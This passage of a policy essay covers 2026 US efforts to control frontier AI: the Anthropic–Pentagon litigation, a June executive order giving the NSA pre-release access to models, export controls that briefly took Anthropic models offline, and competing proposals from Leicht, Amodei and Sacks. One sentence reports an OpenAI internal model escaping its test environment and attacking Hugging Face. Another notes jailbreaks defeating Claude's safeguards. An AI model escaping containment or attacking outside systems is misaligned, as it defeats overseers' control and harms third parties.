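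The federal appeals court in Washington was more receptive to that argument. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing military functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Katsas also thought it was Hegseth's job to balance the risks of a new technology (Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

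On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon is allowed to remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of work done for the department.

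That resembles a customer choosing not to buy, which is not state control in any strong sense. Hegseth's post went much further. As worded, it would have barred a firm that sewed army uniforms from paying for Claude to do its accounts. A rule like that lets an official decide who may use an AI system for purposes unrelated to defence.

Safety advocates are hard to blame for this, because Trump and Hegseth drove the dispute and wanted fewer restrictions on military AI. But part of the judges' reasoning matched what safety researchers had argued for years. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and the court then allowed the Pentagon to exclude a company that refused to let its model run weapons by itself.

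### The order of 2 June 2026

On 2 June Trump then signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that applied to every leading developer. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls it his administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. He had pulled an earlier version on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. That draft would have asked developers to share their models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The signed order reduced this to 30 days.

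The order has three parts. One tells agencies to strengthen the defences of federal networks and essential services, and another tells prosecutors to give priority to crimes in which people use AI to break into computers. The part about frontier models works in stages:

1. A group of agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), has 60 days to devise secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.
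2. The NSA decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask about a model that it is still building.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who receive the model before everyone else.

The trusted partners would get the model only after the 30 days, so the public would wait longer. A hospital or bank among the partners could use its early access to find and fix its weak points before criminals had the same tool.

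The differences from the Biden AI order are larger than the word "voluntary" suggests:

| | Biden AI order, 2023 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' participation | Compulsory reports | Voluntary access |
| Which models | Those above a published amount of computing | Those above a secret score |
| Who applies the test | Commerce Department | NSA, which has the final say |
| What the government gets | Information about the model | The model itself, before release |
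| Power to refuse a release | None | None |

Keeping the tests secret makes sense because publishing the hacking tasks could help attackers and let developers train a model to avoid the threshold. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats companies equally. The agency also has a conflict of interest, because it spies on foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, and it would see a model's hacking abilities before most of the people who have to defend against them.

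The executive order states that it does not authorise compulsory licences or clearance before release, and it sets no penalty for refusing to take part. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a company that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. They also see continuity between the order and the voluntary promises that Biden's White House obtained in 2023.

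The order's main advocate inside the administration seems to have been Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. According to Leicht, in *Locked Down*, small banks' worries about cyberattacks drew Bessent into the subject. David Sacks, the AI safety movement's best-known opponent, fought the first draft but won only a short delay and the cut in the review period. If Leicht is right, the order came from a cabinet member whom few people would place in that movement.

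Safety groups had wanted officials to examine models before release, and to that extent they got what they asked for. But they had mostly wanted a civilian office to do this, and NIST, which houses that office, has only a consulting role. The order focuses on cyberattacks, while many advocates were at least as worried about systems that escape human control. According to Leicht, the White House declined in August to publish the framework that was supposed to explain how access would work.

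### Eighteen days offline

On 12 June, ten days after the order, export controls forced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. They returned on 30 June.

Export law limits what foreigners may receive, but a sufficiently broad control can also take an AI model away from Americans. AI companies sell access over the internet to customers in many countries, and cannot easily tell which of their users in the United States are foreign nationals. Such a control can therefore leave a company with no practical choice except to withdraw the model from everybody.

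Leicht describes the controls as an overreaction by an administration that "did not feel included" in decisions about the model. He does not name the official who asked for the controls. Anthropic had to demonstrate its classifiers and explain where they might fail before the government would accept Fable 5. Classifiers are filters that recognise dangerous requests so that the model refuses them. Leicht recalls "agonising rounds of negotiation" before the administration was satisfied with this technical safeguard.

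Those terms have consequences for developers of open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep a filter in place, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove it. If officials apply the same standard to open models with similar abilities, their developers won't be able to meet it with a filter. Andreessen had feared that the Biden administration would restrict open models, but it published a report against such restrictions. The president he supported set the precedent that most threatens those models.

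Officials also told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 series, apparently without needing formal controls, and the company later released it in stages. They stopped Anthropic from widening access to Project Glasswing, through which it had shared a model with a restricted group. Leicht thinks developers comply because they fear something worse and because their own models' abilities increasingly alarm them. He doubts that any sensible company will now release a frontier model without asking first.

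A request of this kind is state control by informal pressure, which is harder to challenge than a written rule. Anthropic could sue Hegseth because he had signed a formal finding. A company that agrees to wait after a phone call has no decision to appeal, and the public may never learn what the official said or whether the delay prevented any harm.

In 2024, Biden's AI Safety Institute found that jailbreaks regularly defeated Claude's safeguards, and its formal role was to tell Anthropic. About eighteen months later, officials who had mocked the institute's purpose were deciding when models could go on sale. Congress had passed no general law on frontier models in the meantime, so these officials must have relied on powers that already existed when Biden was president. This weakens the excuse that Biden's officials could do nothing without Congress, though they may have doubted that courts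 would uphold this use of export law. Biden's officials also had less reason to try, given the models of 2024.

### Why control grew

The Trump administration loosened federal control of AI in 2025 and tightened it in 2026. Safety advocates were out of favour in both years, so their absence can't explain the change.

Models' capabilities had changed a great deal. Arnold & Porter point out that recent systems could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed, and that criminals would eventually have the same ability. Alarm about this explains the June order well, including its subject and the involvement of banks. It also explains why OpenAI, which was not a party to Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, had to delay GPT-5.6. But it does not explain that quarrel. Hegseth wanted to use Claude for more things than Anthropic allowed, and did not at first argue that it was too capable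 for the armed forces to use safely.

A second possibility is that advocates had prepared the way for state control. They had argued for years that frontier models could be as dangerous as weapons and should be tested before release. The federal testing office they had supported was still running, and Leicht writes that officials brought it back into their plans after it had seemed unlikely to survive. Without the advocates' work, Bessent might have had fewer ideas about what to do when the banks called. But testing software for security flaws is an old practice, and the NSA already knew about hacking. The advocates' work probably affected the form of the controls more than whether the government imposed any.

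Anthropic is a more plausible source of influence than the nonprofits. On 10 June, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay about how much faster AI was moving than political institutions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his view that the government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments. The export controls followed two days later. The essay is unlikely to have prompted them, since an essay rarely leads to export controls that quickly and Amodei had not asked for an order against his own products. The company's months of warnings may have had more effect. Its decision to keep some models from the general public was also more convincing evidence to officials than any essay that Anthropic itself considered those models dangerous.

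Officials may also have wanted power over a company they disliked. In the Pentagon case, Judge Lin's finding of retaliation strongly supports this. So does the order of events, because the threat to call Anthropic a security risk came before Hegseth's finding and depended on whether the company would sign a contract. Two appeals court judges decided that Hegseth had a reasonable basis for his finding, but that doesn't rule out the possibility that he also held a grudge.

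The motive behind the export controls is much less certain. They applied only to Anthropic and came during its lawsuits against the government, which is consistent with officials using them as leverage. But they ended after 18 days, and the negotiations, as far as Leicht describes them, centred on the quality of a safeguard. An offer to lift the controls in return for the "any lawful use" clause would be good evidence of leverage. If the NSA had warned before 12 June that foreigners were using Fable 5 to find flaws in American networks, alarm would be the better explanation. The simplest explanation is that officials were frightened of the models and more willing to act harshly because they were Anthropic's.

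None of the three explanations requires a safety advocate in a government post. This is strong evidence against the claim that Matheny, Buchanan and their colleagues were the reason Washington wanted control over AI. It is weaker evidence against Thiel's broader worry that fear of catastrophe leads governments to claim powers without a clear limit. Trump's officials did roughly that after they became afraid, although they mostly feared cyberattacks and had spent the previous year complaining of alarmism.

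### Leicht's case that both sides should fear a lockdown

In early 2025, Anton Leicht saw little sign that the security agencies were taking over AI, and he warned that predictions of a takeover might cause one. By August 2026, when he wrote *Locked Down*, he expected the agencies to gain control whatever anyone did and wanted to limit the damage, an attitude he calls "optimistic fatalism".

Leicht's argument starts from the state's monopoly on violence. Governments have usually taken control of technologies that threatened it, such as tanks and missiles. They failed with encryption, which was too easy to copy. AI should be easier to control because it depends on huge data centres, scarce chips and investors who need the government's goodwill. Leicht adds that a government with the most advanced AI could use it to watch for rivals developing their own, so its control might last.

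He expects it to grow through many small steps. A company asks permission before releasing a model, then a cloud provider before hosting one, then an international business before moving a model's weights abroad. Each step follows a real scare. Officials begin with a drastic measure, give up part of it when people complain, and keep the rest. Once the NSA sees a model before release, it can delay the release by testing slowly, without forbidding it, and the company has to explain why waiting a little longer would hurt.

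Leicht thinks this should worry safety advocates as much as the people who want AI to advance quickly. Accelerationists would lose open access to the best models, under secret rules that neither customers nor voters could influence. Safety advocates would lose the chance to correct mistakes. After one of OpenAI's internal models escaped its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, two independent groups, Redwood Research and METR, were asked to work out what had gone wrong. In a more secretive system, an intelligence agency with less expertise might investigate instead and classify the results. It might also accept an unreliable model because a politician wanted it used, which is close to what Khlaaf and Myers West fear.

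The events of 2026 support Leicht's account of small steps better than his claim that the steps lead in only one direction. The controls on Fable 5 ended after 18 days, and the contractor ban failed in one court. He would answer that the habit of asking permission survived both reversals. That may be so, but it would take several more releases to know. His comparison with encryption also depends on frontier AI staying expensive, but the computing power needed for a given ability has been falling.

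His proposals are meant to spread power out rather than stop the state from acting:

- Civilian agencies such as CAISI should keep a role, because Congress and the public can supervise them more easily than the NSA.
- Private evaluators should test models and become so good at it that officials have no reason to move the work into a secret agency.
- Congress should pass the FRONTIER Act of Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, or at least some basic law, before the next emergency.
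- A body like the one that investigates American plane crashes should be able to demand evidence after an AI accident, without also having the power to regulate.
- Whistleblowers should have stronger protection, including those who work where AI companies and the military meet.

He suggests that developers of open models research how to remove dangerous abilities so thoroughly that a user can't train them back in. Such evidence might persuade an official who was unmoved by arguments about freedom.

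Outside evaluators are the most attractive of these ideas, but they would depend on the companies for access, which gives them a reason to avoid offending the companies. If the government licensed them, they would have a reason to avoid offending officials too. A law could reduce both pressures by guaranteeing access and letting evaluators appeal the loss of a licence. An evaluator can also lose work to the NSA despite being better at testing models, because an agency with secret information can always say that outsiders don't have all the facts.

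Leicht wants Congress to act soon because late laws can be worse. He cites the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in haste after the attacks of 11 September 2001, giving the executive more power. But passing a law quickly now could repeat that mistake, and Leicht concedes that waiting might produce a better bill. His hoped-for coalition also faces an obstacle, because safety groups and accelerationists may fear each other more than they fear the security agencies. The safety groups had already rejected the Trahan draft, and many accelerationists regard any official examination of models as the start of a licence system.

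### Amodei's request and Sacks's reply

On 30 November 2026 Amodei asked Congress to give the government openly some of the power that officials had used informally in June. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still opposed stopping or pausing AI development, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposed five principles for a law:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
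- Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would examine the models. Officials could block a release, and also training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- Abilities could not advance past certain thresholds unless safety and security had kept up.

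The waiting period is meant to slow a cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check them. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic had set itself a wait of only 14 days. The company had also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters improved.

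The power to block training is much stronger than anything in the Biden AI order, and stronger than the permits Andreessen said he feared, if those had covered only releases. Someone who believes that safety-minded people want the state to control AI can therefore cite Amodei's own words. But Amodei also wanted a proper administrative process "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Such a process would normally give a company written reasons, a known standard and some way to appeal. Anthropic had recently faced judgements it considered arbitrary.

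The Pentagon case suggests that process might protect companies less than Amodei hopes. Hegseth acted under a law that set conditions, and Anthropic got a hearing in court, but the appeals judges still left him largely free to weigh the risks because the subject was national security. If judges treat decisions about frontier models the same way, an official could follow every step and still block a release for bad reasons. To prevent this, a law would have to specify what evidence the official needs and require judges to examine it closely.

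Sacks replied the same day, calling the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that the duties impose fixed costs "that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses now use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He also attacked a proposed threshold of 10^25 training operations, which he said was about a hundredth of what leading models use (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

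This part of his reply has merit. At the prices used earlier for the Biden order, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. If the duties cost $10 million a year, they would add about 70 per cent to that cost. For a company that spends $1.4 billion on a run 100 times as large, they would add less than 1 per cent.

But this objection is only to where the threshold is set. Parekh describes Amodei's framework as limited to companies at or near the frontier. In October, Sacks criticised a draft bill that used the same threshold and said Anthropic had written it, but he conceded that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Congress could raise the threshold or, as in SB 53, reserve the heaviest duties for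 companies with large revenues. Either change would provide less protection against small models, which also worry safety advocates.

Sacks's preferred remedy is product liability, under which people sue a developer after its product harms them. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, contrasts this with a system of official approval. Liability gives no official a way to punish a company by withholding permission, an advantage that is easier to appreciate after the events of 2026. It works best when victims can identify the cause and the company can pay. It would do little about a disaster that bankrupted the developer or left nobody able to sue.

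The charge of capture fits the companies' behaviour better than it did in 2025, when Anthropic was the only major laboratory to support California's SB 53. Within hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a global pact to keep people in control, and Microsoft's head of AI said that week that there was no way forward without regulation. The companies might be acting as a cartel, or they might have become afraid of their products. Anthropic had also accepted a six-week delay in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, which a company that only wanted to keep out start-ups would have no need to do.

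By then the companies had tried a voluntary agreement, which they signed at the White House on 29 September. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement since Amodei's first call for a slower pace in September. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected Trump to veto any regulation, and that a bill would then need enough votes to override him. Until one passes, the government will keep using export law, purchasing law and phone calls to decide what companies may release.
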